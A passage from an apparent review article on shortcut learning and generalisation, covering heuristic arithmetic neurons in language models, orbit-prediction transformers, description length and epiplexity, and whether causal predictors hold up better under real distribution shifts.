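Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a pattern of this kind. For 226 − 68, the correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many of these neurons each raise its score a little. Nikankin and colleagues call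 this a bag of heuristics.

Such a collection of patterns takes far fewer bits to describe than a lookup table, but far more than the method of adding digit by digit and carrying. There are 501,501 sums of two whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000, and listing their answers at about 10 bits each would take 5 million bits. Knowing that a result lies between 150 and 180 narrows the 1,001 possible answers to 31. That supplies about 5 of the 10 bits, and the same pattern applies to thousands of problems.

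To check that the patterns cause the right answers, the researchers switched neurons off. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching problems by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Disabling neurons chosen to suit each individual problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns. On problems that the model got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer less total support, even though these problems had slightly more matching patterns on average.

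Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could look for a switch like the one in grokking. They found that the patterns built up gradually, with no such switch between step 23,000, when the model first did arithmetic well, and the end of training at step 143,000. At each stage, the patterns that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all the patterns' total contribution, and disabling 25 matching neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero.

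This is good evidence that the models had settled on neither a table nor the schoolbook method, but weaker evidence that training fails to compress. A model that receives 226 as one token can't easily work through its digits, so a method that is short on paper may be long for the network. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with a separate token for each digit might give different results. The researchers also defined the patterns themselves, and the network may organise its arithmetic in a way that people don't recognise. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the findings don't show how the models of 2026 do arithmetic.

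### Orbits and Newton's laws

In physics, one short law can cover an enormous amount of data. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the 17th century. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from his law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

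They then gave the trained network a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and supplied 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. A network that organises its predictions around masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples, because force is a simple function of those quantities. The network's predictions for the remaining 99% were poor, while a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with equally few examples.

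In a larger version, they trained the network on forces from thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. With the method that had access to the true quantities, the search found the correct law every time. One law for all five samples would be a much shorter description than five separate ones, so the network had evidently not compressed this task as far as possible. However, the formulas describe the force predictions after further training, and needn't match what the network uses to predict positions.

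Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves until about 90% or more of the moves they predicted were legal. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that keeps track of the board should treat those orders alike when it learns a new task. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the transformer scored 0.70, almost exactly the same as a transformer with no training on Othello. Training on Othello did improve the scores of recurrent networks and related designs.

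When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the board it produced usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. Networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the legal moves were the same. This makes sense for a learner that only has to predict the next move, since a description of the legal moves can leave out much of the board. Such a description is a poor basis for other tasks, such as deciding which player has more pieces, and networks that kept better track of the board did better on those tasks.

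Freeborn calls this kind of result fractured understanding. On this hypothesis, networks capture real regularities, but usually as many pieces, each reliable in a limited area, rather than as a few principles that apply everywhere. A fractured model can be much shorter than a lookup table and still be much longer than the shortest description.

### How context decides between Kepler and Newton

The failure to learn Newton's law turned out to depend on details of the set-up. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The network began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours, and learned this only roughly. A network with an inaccurate map of space can't reliably calculate distances, or the forces that depend on them.

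Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up as the network predicted further ahead, so the researchers added noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to correct them. They also varied how many past positions the network could see and tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from its internal activity. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity the formula recovered.

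| Past positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |

Given 100 positions, the network fits an ellipse to the orbit and continues it. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse easily, but they are enough to work out the planet's velocity and the force on it, and from those its next position. As with context isolation, removing part of the input took away one way of solving the task and left another, and someone had to know which part to remove. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's equations need only two.

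The network with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately. An ellipse fitted to 100 noisy points is less sensitive to an error in any one point than a force calculated from two points. So on this data, training for accurate prediction does not favour Newton's law.

Description length also gives a network little reason to learn the force law. Both research groups simulated planets that don't pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A rule that continues ellipses needs no exception list for these orbits, just as the background rule needs none when every bird is on its usual background. If the planets noticeably disturbed one another's orbits, there would be exceptions, and the force law would then save bits. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better on data unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. They also showed only that the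 forces can be read from the network's activity. We don't yet know whether the force-based network could learn new physical tasks from a few examples, a test the original network failed.

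## How the description language changes what counts as short

A rule's length depends on the language used to describe it. Schoolbook addition is short on paper but may be long for a language model. The 20 bits for the background rule and the 300 for the shape rule come from an invented code, and another code could reverse their order. The claims "short rules generalise" and "shortcuts are short" are therefore meaningless until someone specifies the description language.

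### The invariance theorem

The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. A universal language is one in which people can write any program, such as Python or LISP. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant C such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so switching from B to A adds at most a fixed number of bits. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) proves a version in which an interpreter of e bits adds 2e + 1 bits, because the code also has to mark where the interpreter ends. The same argument works for switching from A to B. The constant C doesn't depend on x, so it matters less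 as the objects get longer.

For a finite data set, however, C can exceed every length being compared. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's example, but the whole shape rule takes only 300 bits. Suppose C is 200. In another language, the shape rule could take 100 bits and the background rule 220, so the shape rule would be shorter from the start. In a third, they could take 500 and 10 bits, and the data set would need about 1,710 birds before the shape rule gave the shorter description.

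C has no upper limit that holds across all languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to give any chosen string a short description by changing an existing language so that one very short program runs the long program for that string. The same method can reverse which of two strings is simpler. One could try to exclude such languages as unnatural. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests judging the encoding scheme instead of the machine, since the two choices are equivalent and people have better intuitions about encodings. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the search for a natural universal machine as a long-standing open question. Requiring a short interpreter on some reference machine still leaves that machine to be chosen.

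If the shortcut makes mistakes on the training data, its description must include a list of exceptions. As the data grows, that list eventually becomes longer than any fixed difference in length between the two rules, so the other rule gives the shorter total description even in a language where the shortcut itself is shorter to state. If the shortcut makes no mistakes, the choice of language alone determines which rule is shorter.

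The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this difficulty in the 1950s. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is therefore grue if it is green. In ordinary English, "all emeralds are grue" is a longer rule than "all emeralds are green", because the definition of grue includes a date. For someone whose basic words are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of green includes the date instead. The two rules fit the evidence gathered before the date equally well but make different predictions about emeralds examined later, so choosing the shorter rule only follows a preference already built into the vocabulary.

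### How earlier training changes the price of a rule

A network that starts from random weights has to learn what feathers, bills and feet look like. Suppose describing these parts takes up most of the shape rule's 300 bits, and earlier training on other photographs has already supplied them. The rule then only has to specify which parts to combine, which might take 60 bits. The break-even point with the background rule falls from about 978 birds to (60 − 20)/0.2864, or about 140, of which 7 are exceptions.

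Earlier training can also shorten the description of the shortcut. The table shows when the shape rule becomes the shortest description, given that the background still classifies 95% of birds correctly.

| What earlier training supplies | Background rule | Shape rule | Shape rule shortest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 20 bits | 300 bits | 978 birds |
| Parts of birds | 20 bits | 60 bits | 140 birds |
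| Almost the whole shape rule | 20 bits | 25 bits | 25 birds |
| Parts of landscapes | 5 bits | 300 bits | 1,030 birds |
| Parts of birds and landscapes | 5 bits | 60 bits | 192 birds |

In the third row, the learner switches directly from the lookup table to the shape rule, and the background rule is never the shortest description. If the background rule had been right for every bird, it would have stayed shorter than the shape rule in all five rows.

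A shorter description also lowers the limit on the shape rule's error rate, from 2.1% to 0.45% with 10,000 photographs. The theorem applies because the earlier training used different photographs, so the code was fixed before the new data arrived.

One can also read a network's architecture as part of a description language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses two-part codes in which the architecture determines which function each setting of the weights computes, and a probability distribution over the weights determines how many bits each setting takes. Changing either one changes the language. Shaw and colleagues proved a counterpart of the invariance theorem for transformers. As the number of layers and the context grow, the shortest description under certain codes is at most a constant longer than under any other two-part code. In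 their construction, the weights act as an interpreter, and extra tokens at the start of the input hold the program.

They caution that the constant becomes negligible only for complex data sets. Even with a good language, training may not find the short descriptions in it. On an algorithmic task, their objective favoured a simple solution they had built by hand, but standard optimisers didn't find such a solution from random weights.

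Some evidence suggests that this reading describes real networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) recounts an experiment by Hermann and Lampinen in which two image features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks usually favoured the feature that was easier to extract from the untrained network with a linear formula. The preference therefore came partly from the architecture and the starting weights.

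*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured the effect of pretraining in bits. Alice sends Bob labels for linguistic features such as syntax, and both already have a language model's internal representation of each sentence. The labels took fewer bits when the model had been pretrained on more text. Most of the reduction came within the first 100 million words, and sooner for syntax. The part of the code that describes the classifier was usually shortest with an untrained language model, because the classifier could hardly learn the features. This is what one would expect if, before pretraining, describing the rule took more bits than it saved on the labels.

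Pretraining doesn't necessarily favour the intended feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measured description lengths inside GPT-2 for pairs of intended and misleading features. In one sentiment task, the misleading feature had a length of 171 and the intended one 907. In another, the misleading feature had a length of 897 and the intended one 159. Fine-tuned models tended to rely on whichever feature was easier to extract. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) found a more favourable case, in which pretraining a model to fill in hidden words made it less reliant on individual words that misleadingly predict the label.

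Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data, such as pictures of each bird pasted onto many backgrounds. The simpler account of its effect is that the new pictures add exceptions to the background rule without changing the length of the rule itself, though it could also be interpreted as moving to a language in which rules that depend on the background take longer to describe. Hiding the background altogether, as in context isolation, fits the idea of a new language better, because the learner can no longer express the background rule.

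### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

If pretraining lowers the price of a rule, fine-tuning should need less information when the model already has the relevant ability. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues (January 2026) propose a way to measure this. Alice sends n labels with the prequential code, starting from the pretrained model. Excess description length (EDL) is the total number of bits she sends, minus the number the finished model would need for n new labels from the same distribution:

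EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ\*).

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the number of bits needed to encode label yᵢ before the model trains on it, and L_test(θ\*) is the finished model's average number of bits per new label. Suppose 1,000 bird labels take 350 bits and the finished model needs 0.05 bits per new label. The EDL is then 350 − 50 = 300 bits. A model that already recognises the parts of birds might need only 110 bits for the same labels, which gives an EDL of 110 − 50 = 60 bits.

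Subtracting the loss on new cases, instead of the loss on the training set, means that a model gets no credit for memorising. Donoway and colleagues proved that EDL is never negative on average, provided that no training step makes predictions on new cases worse on average. Five toy models show how the measure behaves:

- **Random labels.** With k equally likely labels, Alice sends about n log₂ k bits and the finished model would need as many for new labels, so the EDL is zero.
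- **Choosing among known rules.** If a model is unsure which of eight equally likely skills a task requires, 3 bits are enough to identify the right one, however complicated the skill is.
- **Rare cases.** A rule that saves 1 bit per case on 5% of cases improves the average by only 0.05 bits.
- **Many separate concepts.** If a task needs 100 concepts and each example illustrates one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. The information gained per example rises as the set nears completion and falls afterwards.
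- **Answer format.** A model quickly learns to write "The answer is" before its answer, which causes an early burst of EDL unrelated to the task. Counting only the bits for the answer itself avoids this.

In its second toy model, the paper suggests that a yes-or-no label can supply many bits about which rule is right. A very surprising label can, but on average a label can't supply more than its entropy, which is at most 1 bit.

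Donoway and colleagues use these models to derive different patterns for the two kinds of fine-tuning. When fine-tuning draws out an existing ability, total EDL should be small compared with the improvement, and EDL per example should fall steadily as the training set grows. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, total EDL should be large, and EDL per example may rise before it falls.

A companion study, *Bits That Count*, found these patterns in several families of language models, on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Drawing out an ability a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. In a controlled experiment that Donoway and colleagues preview, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication reduced the information needed for a later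 task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the best evidence for treating pretraining as a change of language, because the researchers changed the earlier training and measured how much information the later task then needed. The reduction in the invented example, from 300 bits to 60, is smaller, a factor of five.

Restricting how much of a model can change gives a similar result. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. The training method alone doesn't show whether training created a capability or elicited an existing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that imitating good demonstrations can give a model new behaviour, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour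 more likely.

Like other prequential measures, EDL depends on the training algorithm. It also does not test for shortcuts, because the new labels come from the training distribution. A model that already recognises landscapes could learn the background rule from a few examples. The low EDL would correctly show that the model already had the ability, but the model would still fail when the backgrounds changed.

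### Short programs that take too long

Kolmogorov complexity counts a program's length but not its running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Marc Finzi and colleagues, January 2026) shows why this matters with cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so 8 bits, one for each combination, specify the whole rule. Predicting the row many steps ahead is easy in principle, since one can apply the rule repeatedly.

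Finzi and colleagues trained one transformer to predict a later row of the cellular automaton rule 54 directly and another to work through the intermediate rows. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. With little computing power, the direct model did better, apparently by learning the patterns and the results of their collisions. These need a longer description than the 8-bit rule, but predicting with them takes less computation. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the estimated length of the best model fell sharply.

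Sometimes a short program runs quickly but takes too long to find. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. A 256-bit seed might produce a million digits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is little more than 256 bits. A learner that sees only the digits would have to search for the seed, and until it finds it, it needs about 1 bit to describe each digit. Manoj and Srebro's short program for fitting noisy labels also takes too long to find.

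### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure the structure that a learner can extract with limited computation. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. For data X, they define it as follows:

1. Set a time limit T.
2. Consider only programs P that can, within that limit, generate samples and calculate the probability of any possible data.
3. For each program, add its own length to the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities: |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)].
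4. Choose the program P\* with the smallest total.
5. The length of P\* is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The average number of bits still needed for the data is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

In the original bird example, the shortest description of 500 labels uses the background rule. If all the rules run within the time limit, the labels have an epiplexity of 20 bits and an entropy of 143 bits. With 5,000 labels, the shortest description uses the shape rule, so epiplexity is 300 bits and entropy is 0.

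Three cellular automata illustrate the difference between structure, measured by epiplexity, and randomness, measured by entropy. A network had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Under rule 15, it soon predicted almost perfectly, so the data had little of either. Under rule 30, its predictions never improved, so the data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the network kept improving as it trained, and the epiplexity was high.

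MDL takes the data as given and looks for the shortest model. Epiplexity can instead be used to choose data whose best model is long, in the hope that such data will supply more of the parts that make later rules short to describe.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on chess by training one model on records that listed a game's moves and then the final position, and another on records that gave the final position first. The second order had higher epiplexity and is harder to predict, because the model has to infer how the game reached that position. After further training, the two models were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the second was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Both models were trained on the same games, so the quality of play doesn't explain the difference, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

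Among the types of data compared, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games. Small images had the lowest, with over 99% of their information random. This ranking agrees with the observation that pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images, though text and images differ in many other ways.

The epiplexity paper warns that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it measures how much structure there is, not whether it is relevant. In the earlier example of 20,000 birds, the watermark model gives an epiplexity of 2,000 bits, nearly seven times the length of the shape rule, but it is no use for a new camera.

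### Choosing training data by epiplexity

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested whether choosing data for high epiplexity improves a model. In one experiment, they trained a separate language model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text. Estimated epiplexity correlated with the models' average accuracy on seven other tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05), but five points are few for a correlation.

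Their selection method, EpiSelect, predicts how quickly the model's loss will fall on each source of text, then samples more from the sources predicted to add the most epiplexity. They compared it with no selection and with ADO, an earlier method that favours sources on which the loss is falling fast. They trained every model on 15 billion tokens from a collection with 30 sources. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks without further training.

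| Model size | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

In the larger model, EpiSelect was best or tied for best on nine of the ten tasks. Its half-point lead over ADO is small but larger than the variation between the three training runs. In the smaller model, the two methods were practically equal. These tasks test whether a model can do something new, unlike the bird problem, where a shortcut fails on a familiar task under new conditions.

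Su and colleagues also trained a text generator to produce synthetic data with high epiplexity. They started from GPT-2 and measured performance after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language tasks. The average score rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But synthetic text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised it to 76.0, and two other ways of training the generator gave 75.9 and 76.3, so most of the gain didn't depend on epiplexity. About 2.2 of the 2.8 points came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the original model's score varied widely between runs.

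The researchers note that their models were small and that they maximised only an estimate of epiplexity. When they repeated the experiment starting from random weights instead of GPT-2's, the synthetic data made almost no difference to the score. The method evidently relied on what GPT-2 had already learned from real text.

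## Whether causal predictors do better under real shifts

The third view claims that causal rules become the shortest descriptions once conditions vary, and that they predict better after a shift. Researchers can test the second claim without measuring description length. They train one predictor on the causes of the outcome and another on every available variable, then compare the two under new conditions.

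A predictor limited to causes of the answer is more restricted than the causal rules described so far. If the task is to identify a bird's species, for example, such a predictor would have to ignore the shape of the bill, because bill shape is an effect of species. Whether ignoring an effect helps depends on how much its relation to the answer changes when the distribution shifts.

### A worked example

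Suppose X₁ is a patient's exposure to some risk, Y is the severity of the resulting illness, and X₂ is a symptom:

Y = X₁ + N₁

X₂ = bY + N₂

X₁ and the noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The number b measures how strongly the illness produces the symptom. It is 1 in training but may differ elsewhere, for instance where a drug suppresses the symptom.

The causal predictor guesses that Y equals X₁. It misses by N₁, so its average squared error is 1 whatever b is.

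When b is 1, X₁ and X₂ each miss Y by an independent amount with variance 1. The best linear predictor is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2, which has an error of 0.5. If b changes but the predictor doesn't, the average misses Y by

[(1 − b)X₁ + (2 − b)N₁ − N₂] / 2,

so its squared error is ((1 − b)² + (2 − b)² + 1)/4. That comes to 1.5 when b is 0 and 3.5 when b is −1. It equals the causal predictor's error when b² − 3b + 1 = 0, which means b is about 0.38 or 2.62. Between those values the average predicts better, and outside them the causal predictor does. The symptom can therefore lose more than half its strength before relying on it becomes a mistake.

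The table adds a predictor that gives X₂ a smaller weight. The rest of the weight goes to X₁.

| Weight on X₂ | b = 1 (training) | b = 0.8 | b = 0 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.705 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

A learner that compresses the training data will use the symptom. If the noise is normally distributed, halving the squared error saves half a bit per patient, so including a coefficient that takes 10 bits to state shortens the total description once there are more than 20 patients. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) derives a similar conflict for a linear model whose training data include some interventions. In that model, the predictor with the lowest training loss isn't robust.

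### Best in the worst case

If b can take any value, no predictor has a better worst case than the causal one, which has an error of exactly 1 for every b. When b is 0, X₂ is pure noise, so no predictor can have an error below 1. This argument requires only one possible environment in which the symptom is useless.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a general version, which *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) summarises. A set of variables is invariant if the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in every environment. The best predictor from an invariant set has the smallest worst-case squared error over all distributions that share that conditional distribution. Nastl and Hardt (2024) spell out in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* when the direct causes of Y form such a set. The data must include all the direct causes, the mechanism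 that produces Y must stay the same, and the new environments must come from interventions on the other variables.

The causal predictor is not always best when the possible changes are small. If b always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the average has a largest error of 0.875, so it beats the causal predictor even in the worst case. Anchor regression uses this idea to choose a linear predictor that is best against shifts of limited size. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* gives conditions under which the best worst-case predictor uses a "stable blanket", a set of variables that can include effects of Y if their relation to Y is stable.

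### Searching for invariant predictors

Invariant causal prediction (ICP; Peters et al., 2016) uses data from several environments to look for the causes of Y. It tests whether Y depends on each subset of the variables in the same way in all environments, and returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the mechanism for Y never changes, the true set of causes should pass, so every variable ICP returns should be a cause.

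This caution can cause ICP to return no variables. Suppose b is 1 in one environment and 0 in another, and nothing else differs. The subset containing only X₁ passes, but so does the empty subset, because the overall distribution of Y is the same in both environments. No variable therefore appears in every passing subset. If the variance of X₁ also differs between the environments, the empty subset fails and ICP correctly returns X₁.

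Another difficulty is the number of subsets, which is about 1.8 × 10^16 for 54 variables. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) also warns that the constraints behind such methods can become restrictive when interventions affect the response as well, or when the relation between the response and the predictors isn't linear.

Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from 2019, drops the search over subsets. It instead learns a representation, a set of quantities computed from the inputs, for which the same final predictor works best in every training environment. This suits photographs, where no single pixel is a meaningful cause. In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the training loss that is zero only if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

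The linear example shows how IRM can fail. For the average of X₁ and X₂, the best multiplier is (1 + 2b)/(1 + b + b²). This equals 1 when b is 0 or 1, so the average incurs no penalty in either environment, like the causal predictor X₁. Its errors of 0.5 and 1.5 also add up to the same total as the causal predictor's, so IRM scores the two equally. A third environment with b = −1 would separate them, because the best multiplier for the average there is −1. Rosenfeld and colleagues described major failure cases for IRM in 2021, and several groups have since proposed modified versions.

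Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits whose colour usually matches the label in training and usually contradicts it in the test. IRM did much better than ordinary training, but later work found that the result depends on which environments are available. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its baseline methods did poorly on the reversed colours when every training environment had the usual correlation. Adding a training environment with mostly reversed colours brought accuracy in the worst environment much closer to the median.

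*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven data sets, including more realistic images, using the same tuning procedures for all. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. A table in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) shows the same pattern on pictures in four styles, from clip art to photographs. Ordinary training averaged 60.6% and IRM 58.0%, and IRM was behind in every style. These tests are evidence against IRM as a practical method, but weaker evidence about causal predictors, because nobody knows whether IRM found the causal features.

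### Causal features in tables of data

Nastl and Hardt avoided that problem by choosing the causal features themselves. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with separate domains for training and testing. The features include age and education, so they could consult existing research on what causes what.

The researchers sorted the features by how strong the case was that each one causes the outcome. In the diabetes task, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", because diabetes can also affect them, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that it is an effect of the disease. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and chose the best by accuracy in the original domain.

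Predictors that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. They also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal predictors in moving to the new domain on seven tasks. The causal predictors lost less on only one, hospital mortality, where they always gave the most common answer. Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had such features.

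On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four other specialised causal methods also never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP returned any causes on only one of six tasks.

Some of the gap reflects how little information the causal predictors had. For two hospital tasks, the strict causal set contained 5 of 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt may also have misclassified some features, so they removed or added features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set. The exception was in a task about whether a student answers a question correctly, where dropping the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't favour causal predictors either.

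Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the worst-case theorem, but they argue that data like these rarely meet its assumptions. They also note that social scientists don't expect causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes, for example, improved results much less in California than in Tennessee. They suggest a reason why using all the features works. If the domains contain the same kinds of case in different proportions, the best classifier for one can be the best for all. This is true, for instance, when people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in every domain.

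### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by re-examining three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Nastl and Hardt had plotted how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. The relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal and hardly at all for many of the non-causal ones. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured common causes.

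An unrecorded cause can raise a causal predictor's error under shift even when every mechanism for Y is stable. Suppose Y = X₁ + H + noise, where H is unrecorded. In training, H equals X₁ plus independent noise, so the best predictor from X₁ alone is 2X₁. If X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, its mean squared error is 2. If H then stops depending on X₁ and only its noise remains, the error of 2X₁ rises to 3, although Y still responds to X₁ and H as before.

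Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the relation between a group of non-causal features and the target either stayed the same or reversed. The predictor with all the features did better when the relation stayed the same, and the causal predictor did better when it reversed. This supports causal predictors less than it seems to, because the simulation's equation computes the target directly from the supposedly non-causal features. It shows that stable features are useful, whether or not they are causes.

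Both groups accept that a non-causal feature can be stable across the domains someone studies, and that a larger shift favours causal predictors. They disagree about whether the tabular results count against using causal ideas for prediction. The results do count against using only known causes as predictors, since a practitioner with similar data would be missing the same variables, but they don't show what would happen if a shift reversed the relationship between the useful non-causal features and the outcome.

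### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data. One might expect the opposite if shortcuts were a common cause of failure. They trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and random forests, and tested each on its training distribution and on a shifted one. After they rescaled the accuracies with a standard statistical transformation, the models lay close to a straight line.

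For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on new images collected in the same way, accuracy on the original test set explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on the new one. For models tested on satellite images from later years than their training data, the figure was 98.4%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies, but they kept the same linear relationship. All the models lost accuracy after the shift, but those that were more accurate before it remained more accurate.

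There were exceptions. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar tissue slides, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) later reported cases where higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy after the shift.

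The linear example produces both patterns from the same three predictors. As the weight on the symptom rises from 0 to 1/2, the training error falls from 1 to 0.5. The test error also falls when b = 0.8, but it rises when b = 0. A positive trend may therefore only mean that unstable features remained predictive enough in the test, so it doesn't show that models ignore them.

### Whether the benchmarks break shortcuts

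In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the benchmarks themselves. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on a shortcut, and when those conditions hold, the positive trend disappears. Most of the leading data sets they audited still show the trend, so they argue that these data sets can't be used to distinguish a robust model from one that uses shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation sharply.

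Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the concern with chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images show a tube that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could do well in any hospital where most of the positive images come from treated patients, but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the new inputs are unlike those in training, but the process that produces the data is the same. In a correlation shift, a misleading correlation changes or reverses. A benchmark made of diversity shifts can be hard without testing whether a model depends on a misleading correlation.

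A good average can also hide a correlation shift that affects only some cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set and searched the shifted test data for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation between the two accuracies of about −0.3 or lower.

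| Test data | Size of subset | Share of the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from another photo collection | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 250 | 6% |

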